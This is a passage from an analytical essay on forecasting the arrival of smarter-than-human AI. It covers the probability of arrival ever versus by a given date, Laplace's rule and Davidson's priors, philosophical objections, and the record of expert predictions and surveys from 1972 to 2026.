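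These views are compatible because "tractable" can mean either easy to answer confidently or open to further research. It may well be easier to be confident that smarter-than-human AI will come than to name the decade, as with Szilard's bomb. But someone already confident that it will come has little left to learn on that question, while there is always more to measure and calculate about when. Much of the work on timing has produced disagreement rather than knowledge. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Singularity Summit* calls the published answers "as confident as they are contradictory".

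### What a long wait shows

The two questions also have a simple mathematical form. Let $p$ be the probability that the event ever happens, and $F(t)$ the probability that it has happened by year $t$ if it happens at all. Then

$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = p \times F(t)$$

A useful comparison is a desk with eight drawers and an 80% chance of containing a letter, which is equally likely to be in any drawer. You open four drawers and find nothing. Before you started, there was a 40% chance that the letter was in one of the other four and a 20% chance that it was not in the desk. Only those possibilities remain, so the probability that the letter is in the desk is now 40 out of 60, or 67%. After seven empty drawers, it is 33%. When researchers gave people this kind of problem, many thought the probability stayed at 80% throughout.

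The same calculation works for AI. If $p = 0.8$ and half of the timing distribution lies in the next fifty years, then fifty years without an arrival reduce $p$ from 0.8 to 0.67. In general, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1 - F)}{1 - pF}$$

This rule is easier to remember as odds. A probability of 0.8 that the event will ever happen means odds of 4 to 1. If half of the timing distribution passes without the event, the odds halve to 2 to 1. If 90% passes, they fall to a tenth of the original odds, or 0.4 to 1.

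*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a discussion on LessWrong, began with the question of when people should start to lose confidence if AI fails to appear. One participant started with a 90% probability that AI would ever arrive. The table shows how far that probability falls under two views about timing. In one, the date is equally likely to be any year from 2000 to 2100. In the other, it follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years.

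| No AI by | If any year to 2100 is equally likely | If it is probably within a decade of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 90% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% |
| 2090 | 47% | Under 0.1% |

The belief that smarter-than-human intelligence will ever arrive falls slowly at first in both columns, so failed predictions from the early years of AI are weak evidence that it never will. But someone who was fairly sure it would come around 2050 should nearly give up on it if it hasn't arrived by 2070. When their date passes, people often keep $p$ where it was and choose a later date. That is reasonable if they were unsure of the timing all along, because a period without it then also counts as evidence for later arrival, but not if they had claimed to be confident of the date.

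Suppose that AI depends on breakthroughs that can each happen at any time, and that the average total wait from 2000 is fifty years. If AI needs one breakthrough, a century without AI reduces a 90% belief in this theory to about 55%. If it needs five, each taking ten years on average, the belief falls to about 21%. With more steps, unusually slow and unusually fast ones tend to cancel out, so the total time is more predictable and a very long delay is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the theory.

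So waiting provides evidence about whether the event will happen, but only through an assumption about when. This also makes scoring dated forecasts a poor test of $p$. Suppose one forecaster has $p = 0.8$ and $F = 0.5$ for the next fifty years, and another has $p = 0.5$ and $F = 0.8$. Both give a 40% chance of arrival within fifty years, so they will get the same score for that forecast whatever happens. If nothing has arrived by then, the first will still think the event 67% likely to happen eventually, and the second only 17%.

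### Forecasting from the number of failed years

If you know only how long people have been trying to build AI, you can still calculate a date. The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It applies to repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance of success, and treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After $n$ failures and no successes, the probability of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is

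$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

AI research began as a field with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of success in the 24 years to 2050 is then 24/95, or about 25%, and the median year for success is 2097.

That median moves later with each further failure. In 1986, after 30 failures, the rule gave a median of 2017. The median wait is always about as long as the time people have already spent trying, so the rule is not evidence for any particular year.

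Laplace's rule also assumes that success will eventually come. As $m$ grows, the probability approaches 100%, because the rule gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. Starting with $p = 0.8$ to allow for the possibility that success never comes gives an absurd result. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and about a 99% chance within 70 years, so AI should have arrived long ago, and its absence reduces $p$ from 80% to about 5%.

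Tom Davidson addressed this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy by replacing the 50% chance in the first year with a much lower one, based on how often comparable efforts had succeeded. These included ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to develop, rare inventions that transformed society, and famous unsolved problems in mathematics. He called the results semi-informative priors. A prior is a probability assigned before considering the main evidence, and these were "semi-informative" because they used the history of research but ignored how capable AI had become.

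If the chance in the first year is $1/k$, then after $n$ failed years the chance of success in the next $m$ is

$$\frac{m}{k + n + m - 1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $k = 2$. Davidson's central choice was $k = 300$, which gives a probability of 6% for the 24 years to 2050. Davidson also considered values of $k$ from 100, which gives 12%, to 1,000, which gives 2%. The forecast depends mostly on $k$, and a comparison with past technologies can't show whether $k$ should be 100 or 1,000.

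Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so the next decade contains many more trials than an early one did, which raises the probabilities. Taking everything together, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He defined AGI as AI that could do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

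This approach works much better when it allows for the possibility that AI will never be created. With $k = 300$, the chance of success within the first 70 years was only 19% even if AI is achievable, so the failures so far reduce $p$ only from 80% to 76%. Under Davidson's assumptions, the long wait since 1956 is very weak evidence that AI will never be created.

Davidson's numbers are useful mainly as a starting point. His calculation deliberately leaves out a lot of evidence, such as the ability of recent AI systems to converse fluently and write software. Someone who gives 50% by 2036 can accept his method, but has to believe that this evidence is strong enough to overcome a low starting probability.

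### Arguments about whether it can happen

In a 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that there will be human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that it will happen unless something prevents it. One of his arguments for the first step was that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it, and that the simulation would be an AI. Another was that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so people, who do have understanding, should be able to produce it too.

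Chalmers was deliberately vague about time. He meant that human-level AI would come within centuries and the next step within decades after that. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100. His arguments that it will arrive would be equally good if the right date were 2040 or 2340, so "whether" and "when" can be answered separately.

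According to Hutter's summary, Chalmers discussed several kinds of obstacles. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or each improvement may be harder than the last. A disaster might stop the research, or people might prevent it or decide not to continue. Chalmers called this last possibility disinclination. Both he and Hutter thought it was the most likely way for the singularity to fail, though Hutter did not think it very likely.

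Roger Penrose and John Searle denied an earlier step, that a computer could have a mind at all. Penrose's argument relies on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules covering ordinary arithmetic can't prove some true statement. Penrose thinks that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following rules, and he suspects that the brain uses undiscovered physics. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules in their own brain.

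Penrose's view would also not permanently rule out smarter-than-human machines. A participant in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* noted that his view suggests the right kind of quantum machine could do what a brain does. If Penrose is right, engineers will need to discover some physics first, so his objection may be more about when such machines can be built than about whether they can be.

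Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He may be right, but his conclusion makes little difference to a forecast. A program that understood nothing but designed better medicines than any scientist would still surpass people at intellectual work. Searle's argument would lower $p$ only for someone whose definition of intelligence required understanding in his sense.

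In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but did not expect runaway exponential growth in its intelligence afterwards. He therefore predicted smarter-than-human AI sooner than Aaronson did, even though Aaronson expected a singularity and Walsh did not.

Walsh thought one of the strongest arguments was that doing a task well is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. Chalmers had thought it likely that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people could soon improve the learning method and get something smarter. Walsh replied that learning methods often reach a limit that further adjustment cannot raise. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved their learning method. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better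 at learning.

That observation was accurate in 2016 but is less so now. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that AI companies were already using AI systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, though the systems still struggled with longer and less well-defined tasks.

Walsh also argued that successive improvements may shrink. If an AI's first redesign makes it 50% more capable and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its capability approaches but never exceeds twice the original level. The limit depends on how fast the improvements shrink. If each adds 90% as much as the one before, the limit is six times the original level. Such a ceiling would not stop machines from becoming far more capable than people.

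Like some of Vinge's critics in 1998, Walsh pointed to limits from physics and mathematics. But people face the same limits, and he acknowledged that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to them.

Researchers still disagree about runaway growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both relied on growth assumptions that had too little support. Forethought finds some evidence that if AI systems automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This dispute is about what would happen after the first smarter-than-human AI, so someone could accept Thorstad's whole argument and still expect such an AI by 2040.

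### Multiplying uncertain steps

Michael Nielsen, one of Vinge's critics in 1998, later wrote *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which divides Vinge's prediction into three steps. For each step, Nielsen gave the lowest and highest probability that he thought a reasonable person could defend, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
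| Computers reach human intelligence within 100 years | 10% | 90% |
| They quickly make themselves far more intelligent | 10% | 90% |
| This makes the world unrecognisable | 20% | 90% |
| All three | 0.2% | 73% |

Nielsen set these limits because he thought nobody understands intelligence well enough to be more certain. A person who gave human-level AI only a 1% chance within a century would be claiming to know how thought works and why computers can't do it. He considered both ends of the range extreme and thought moderate people would fall between about 1% and 50%. He thought that even the lowest figure, one in 500, made the Singularity close to a serious possibility, though very unlikely. A less extreme person would give it a few percent or more, which he considered quite high for such a remarkable event.

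The calculation is correct, but readers found weaknesses in the method. One pointed out that the result depends on the number of steps. If you split the last step in two and give each half the same 20% to 90% range, the range for the pair becomes 4% to 81%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen correctly answered that splitting a step leaves its true probability the same, but his method was to choose a range for each step separately, and people who do this rarely narrow the ranges when they add steps.

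Another reader argued that the world could change completely without the second step. Human-level AI would be software, so its owners could copy it in minutes and run it faster than a brain. If that alone could transform the world, the multiplication leaves out one way to reach the last step, so the true probability is higher than the product.

Nielsen's first step combines the two questions again, because it has a deadline. His 10% could come from someone who thinks human-level AI is nearly impossible or from someone like Aaronson, who thought it possible but centuries away. More recent surveys have begun to separate these views. In a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey, an expert panel gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and estimated when it would arrive on the assumption that it does so by then.

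### Whether people choose to build it

A more political objection is that talk about dates makes the arrival of AI seem like a natural event, such as an eclipse, when it depends on people's decisions. Fisher and Severini (2025) come close to this view in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before whether the change will be good or bad, but that public debate usually skips it. Someone who is sure that AGI is coming has to believe that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history follows regular patterns over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. In their view, science can't prove any of these beliefs.

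They add that people have long made confident predictions of this kind. The historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal production, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini worry mainly that belief in AGI's inevitability can be self-fulfilling. If governments and companies think somebody will certainly build AGI, each has a reason to try to be first, and the competition brings it about. Vinge had used the same pressure as evidence that the Singularity would happen if it could. Fisher and Severini instead argue that people would have more room to decide what to do about the technology if they recognised how uncertain the outcome is.

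There is good evidence that people's choices affect both whether smarter-than-human intelligence is created and when. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* says that an intelligence explosion becomes far more probable if companies decide to automate AI research. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 4*, the "when" essay in a series on if, when and how the Singularity will happen, makes a similar point about machines built from individual molecules. The author asked when people would have reached the Moon without the Apollo programme. He thought a large, well-funded programme might produce early prototypes of the machines in a decade, but he didn't expect anyone to pay for one, so he estimated 2030 or 2040.

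But a forecast can include these choices. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the leading countries race to build superintelligence and a 40% chance that they agree to slow down. If they race, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is 70%, and if they slow down, the chance is 20%. The overall probability is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 50%. A forecaster can give this estimate without believing that the outcome is inevitable, and a government considering an agreement would learn more from the separate probabilities of 70% and 20% than from the overall 50%.

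The criticism is strongest against forecasts that assume nothing will interfere. Experts answering a survey may be told to suppose that no catastrophe or political decision halts research, and a philosopher may add the condition "absent defeaters". Such forecasts leave out the possibility that people will choose to stop the research. That is legitimate as long as readers remember the condition, but they often forget it and treat the forecast as a reason not to object, even though it depends on nobody objecting.

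People who want to slow AI down also have reason to ask about dates, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and its supporters need some idea of how long they have. Hutter thought it might already be too late to prevent a singularity, because governments find it so hard to resist technology and market forces, but he considered prevention difficult rather than impossible. Whether he was right depends partly on the date, since a later singularity would leave more time to organise.

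### Muehlhauser's limits on confidence

Muehlhauser reviewed the methods available in 2013 and concluded that none could give a reliable date. Trends might break, and events could speed up or slow research. For example, he wrote that a "Sputnik moment" could speed it up by convincing governments that smarter-than-human AI was coming and starting a race to build it. He also wrote that research could slow if Moore's law ended, society collapsed, or researchers had already made the easy discoveries.

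He therefore thought that a reasonable person in 2013 would put the chance of AI arriving within 30 years, by 2043, at less than 70%. That person would also give less than a 70% chance to AI taking more than 100 years, until after 2113.

Muehlhauser's limits exclude Kurzweil's certainty about 2029 and any firm belief in Aaronson's thousands of years, but they allow almost any median year. Within these limits, one person could give 65% by 2043 and have a median of 2030, while another could give only 35% by 2113 and have a median after that year or no median at all.

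He also did not say whether "never" counts as more than 100 years away. If it does, a reasonable person must assign more than 30% probability to AI arriving by 2113, so $p$ must also be more than 30%. Anyone very confident that Searle or Penrose is right would then break the rule. If "never" doesn't count, the rule is only about timing, and a person could think AI almost certainly impossible without breaking it.

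Muehlhauser acknowledged that he didn't explain in detail why he chose 70%. He based his limits on the evidence available in 2013, when no AI system could hold a sensible conversation. Thirteen of the thirty years have now passed, and AI has improved much faster than most people expected, so someone who sees a more than 70% chance of smarter-than-human intelligence by 2043 is no longer clearly overconfident.

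## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Pollsters have asked AI researchers since 1972 when human-level AI will arrive. Others have collected the dates that researchers and futurists volunteered in books, articles and interviews, to find out whether people who work on AI make better predictions than people who don't.

### Ninety-five published dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

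The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a poll. If someone dated only superintelligence, or only a machine somewhat below human level, he used that date unchanged. He also had to interpret ambiguous phrases. "Within thirty years", written in 1970, could become 1985 if read as a range or 2000 if read as a deadline, so some of the 95 dates depend a good deal on his interpretation.

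Predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven dates fell after 2100, so many of the predictors must be wrong by decades no matter when AI arrives. The predicted dates also clustered 16 to 25 years after the predictions were made. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

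This fits an old joke that AI is always twenty years away. A date that soon makes a researcher's work seem important, but it is far enough off that nobody will hold the researcher to it. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster of predictions around twenty years weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Even a real preference would not prove that they were reasoning badly. If AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and nobody learned anything that changed this figure, the median arrival date would be twenty years away in both 1960 and 2010. People who claimed to know the remaining steps would have less excuse, because their estimates ought to get shorter over time.

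The paper also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict AI just before the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 dates fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had spread evenly over sixty years, about nine would have done so by chance, so the law gets very little support. (People might still prefer dates at which they expect to be alive, which is a weaker claim that this test doesn't address.)

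### A misread column

The paper's best-known finding was that expert and non-expert predictions looked the same, which suggested that experts had no special knowledge. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained that this finding rested on a mistake. The public spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert. The label seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without further argument or that somebody else relied on experts' opinions. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the number of supposed experts.

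The paper had therefore put experts who gave reasons in the non-expert group. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and had not always explained them. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong made a new comparison based on who the predictors were.

| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
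|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although the data are sparse. People trying to build AGI expected it soonest, and ordinary AI researchers were more cautious than futurists. This doesn't show that any group knew more than the others. People who already think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have led them to become experts.

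Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that the wider conclusion still held, because experts disagreed enormously, many past predictions had failed, and research on expertise suggested that forecasting AI was a very hard skill to learn. That seems right, since the correction removed a reason to think experts were no better than amateurs but added no evidence that their predictions were good.

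### Who publishes a date

Published predictions are also a biased sample of what people believe. If half of all researchers expect AI within thirty years, and they are three times as likely as the other half to publish a prediction, three quarters of the published dates will be early ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect a bias toward early dates. People tend to write about a danger or an opportunity they think is close, and publishers are probably more interested in alarming claims.

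Collectors can add to the bias. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't name a year. Similarly, if ten authors each write a book about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and the others may have no reason to.

People with strong views are less overrepresented in surveys than in public statements, because people without strong views can answer a survey with little effort. AI Impacts found that median predicted dates were later in surveys than in public statements, but by less than a decade. This comparison can't be used to measure the optimism of people who chose to enter the field, since they are in both groups.

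The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject again for Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close group influence each other, so the 95 predictions represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions.

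### Too little practice

Armstrong and Sotala summarised psychological research on which tasks experts do well. Experts do better at tasks that repeat, that break into parts, and above all that give quick feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. A researcher who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years for a single result. Years of building AI systems may teach researchers a great deal about AI without giving them any practice at forecasting.

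The paper also distinguished insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from a lot of work and money. People predict grind fairly well. Studios often release video games late, for example, but seldom absurdly late, even though making them takes plenty of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict, as the long wait for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. For AI, people don't even know which insights are missing, if any. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power is treating AI as grind, and needs to explain why no further insight is necessary.

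Experts can improve their chances of an accurate forecast by dividing the problem into parts, making interim predictions they can soon check, and writing down their reasoning as an explicit model. In other fields, simple formulas based on experts' own criteria have often been more accurate than those experts' intuitive judgement.

### Michie's poll and the chess players

The earliest survey did better than the famous predictions of its time. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints their answers as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

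| Years until human-level AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 25 |

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. By the end of 1992, eighteen people had been proven wrong. The nineteen who chose fifty years were also too early, at least if an adult's intelligence means the whole range of an adult's abilities. The most popular answer, more than fifty years, was correct. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the group expected a longer wait than people in almost any later survey, so AI researchers can't simply have been saying "twenty years" since the 1950s.

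The published record gives a different impression because the MIRI collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Armstrong's coding rules also counted each poll as one prediction, so the dozens of fairly cautious scientists in Michie's poll had no more weight than a single confident remark.

As MIRI noted, this success is no evidence that experts can predict AI to within a few decades. The poll offered only five answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between twenty and fifty. Anyone who chose "more than 50 years" was correct, whether they expected AI in 2030 or in 5000.

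In 1989, David Levy polled specialists on when a chess program would beat the world champion, and most of them expected it to happen later than it did. Kurzweil came very close by extending a trend. This method is simple to use in chess because players have numerical ratings, calculated from the results of their games. If the best program is 400 points behind the champion and gains 45 points a year, it will catch up in about nine years, as long as the champion doesn't improve.

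The specialists did not do badly as a group, though. The median of their 43 answers lies somewhere between 1998 and 2009, at most twelve years after the true date of 1997. The trend was more accurate. Relying on a single specialist was much riskier, since the answers ranged from 1992 to 2056, plus one "never".

Muehlhauser cited a large review of old technology forecasts which suggested that extending measured trends usually works better than expert judgement, as it did for chess. But human-level AI had no measure of progress equivalent to a chess rating. People extended the trend in computing power instead, and got dates close to those of the experts. Muehlhauser warned that the two sets of dates weren't fully independent, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts may have influenced many of the experts.

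### Small surveys, 2005 to 2013

More than thirty years passed between Michie's poll and the next survey that AI Impacts knows of. In 2005, according to AI Impacts, 26 technology experts gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2040 for AI passing the Turing test and 2045 for AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

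Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in 2011. They asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. People who attend such a conference are likely to take the idea seriously, so their dates may be earlier than those AI researchers in general would give.

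Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", avoiding the phrase "human-level". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
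|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences gave over 40% of the replies, which largely explains why the overall median was as early as 2040. The 29 highly cited authors are a better guide to the field, and Muehlhauser considered theirs the only survey results from mainstream AI scientists chosen by an objective standard. Their answers still varied greatly. The median was 2050, but a few very distant dates pulled the average to 2072.

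The last column is the most relevant to singularity forecasting. Respondents were asked to assume that human-level machine intelligence existed and estimate the chance that some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The overall median for two years was only 10%. Someone who held the overall medians of 50% for human-level AI by 2040 and 75% for superintelligence within thirty years after that would give superintelligence at least a 38% chance by 2070, provided that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. Someone with the medians of the highly cited authors would give it at least 25% by 2080. Most surveys publish a date only for human-level AI, which is too early as an estimate of when machines will far surpass humans.

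Critics of AI had less reason to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised the field for decades, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents for answers to see whether they expected later dates, but only three replied, too few to tell.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys in 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, which avoids the bias of asking only those with a special interest in AGI. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants and used almost the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so readers can compare the answers over time.

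Some participants estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable. In the editions up to 2023, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

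AI Impacts carried out the fourth edition of the survey in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the researchers invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

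| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Wait | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

These figures count against the old joke. If researchers always put AI at the same distance, the date would move one year later each year, but over eight years it moved 19 years earlier. The biggest change came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. (The wait has now shrunk to 18 years, which happens to fall within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.)

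A median date that keeps moving earlier also suggests that researchers adjust their forecasts too slowly. When a year passes without the predicted AI, a forecaster who has learned nothing else should move the median later. Researchers who move it earlier must have seen more progress than they expected. Anyone who can predict that the next surprise will be in the same direction should change the forecast now. Three moves in a row are consistent with slow adjustment but too few to prove it, especially since most of the change came in one step.

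The survey's results appeared 21 months after researchers answered it, so the 2042 forecast predates the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Only about a tenth of those invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

People missing from a survey may have different opinions from those included. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found those at universities more sceptical about explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may know something the others don't. They also have money and careers invested in rapid progress, and it is hard to separate the two influences.

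In a 2018 survey of Americans, reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, more than thirty years before the researchers' date at the time. GovAI doubted that different definitions could explain so large a gap, partly because an earlier pilot survey with another definition had given similar results.

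### How the question changes the answer

Researchers' predictions of when machines will be able to do every task and every occupation are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. But in 2016 researchers predicted that it would become possible 77 years later, and in 2024 they predicted a gap of 56 years.

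AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the random assignment should have produced groups with similar beliefs, so at least one of the dates must differ from what researchers would say if they considered both questions together. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

One possible reason is that the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work can think of many obstacles. "Every task" is more abstract, and people may read it as "nearly every task that matters". The later date might reflect more careful thought, or too much attention to a few unusually difficult jobs. The answers don't show which, so even what researchers believe is uncertain by several decades.

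A pollster can also fix the probabilities and ask for years ("When will there be a 50% chance?") or fix the years and ask for probabilities ("What is the chance by 2045?"). A consistent person who answers 2045 to the first question should answer 50% to the second. AI Impacts finds modest evidence that people forecast later dates when the pollster fixes the years. Perhaps people imagine AI arriving when they have to name a year, but doubt that it will come so soon when they are given one. AI Impacts asks both versions of the question and combines the answers. The Oxford survey and the Müller and Bostrom survey used fixed probabilities, so their dates may be slightly early by comparison.

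Definitions matter at least as much. In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore around 2030, more than a decade before AI Impacts' date. Two years of progress may explain part of the difference, but "a wide range" of tasks is also much less than every task. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed.

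### People who answer "never"

Pollsters have usually left out people who say human-level AI will never come. In the 2011 Oxford survey, five of the 35 respondents doubted to some degree that it would ever exist, and the medians cover only the other 30. Michie's poll put such people in the same category as those who expected it in more than 50 years.

Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never" in place of a year. Two did so for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Someone who ticks "never" for the 90% date may still think AI very likely, but not as likely as 90%. On this reading, about 84% of respondents thought the probability of AI ever being developed was at least 90%, and only 4% thought it was below 50%, assuming that science continues undisturbed.

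The published medians exclude these answers. This hardly matters for the 50% date, because adding seven people to the end of a list of 163 moves the middle by only three or four places. For the 90% date, including the excluded answers moves the middle by fourteen places, so the true median is probably later than the published 2075.

The wording also has a large effect here. At a 2006 Dartmouth conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. MIRI suggests that some voters were thinking of consciousness, and notes that many were students. In the Cybernews poll, which asked about performing tasks, only 4% said nobody could build AGI.

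AI Impacts' method hides this kind of doubt, because the curves it fitted in earlier editions always eventually rise to 100%. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 40% within fifty, but privately thinks the chance will never exceed 50%. Her fitted curve still passes 50% and keeps rising, as if she expected AI eventually. If many respondents think like this, the published date is too early.

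### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. It asks separately whether an event will happen and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

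In April and May 2026 the institute asked the experts how likely it was that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer was 80%. Assuming that this would happen before 2100, the experts gave a median year of 2050 and the superforecasters gave 2047.

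The figures 80% and 2050 are medians of two separate lists of answers, and the person in the middle of one list may be far from the middle of the other. So we can't halve 80% and conclude that the experts give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, although that would be correct for one person who held both opinions. The table shows two invented panels of three experts each.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
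|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, expert A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Panel 1, expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Panel 1, expert C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| **Panel 1, median** | **80%** | **50%** | **24%** |
| Panel 2, expert D | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Panel 2, expert E | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Panel 2, expert F | 30% | 30% | 9% |
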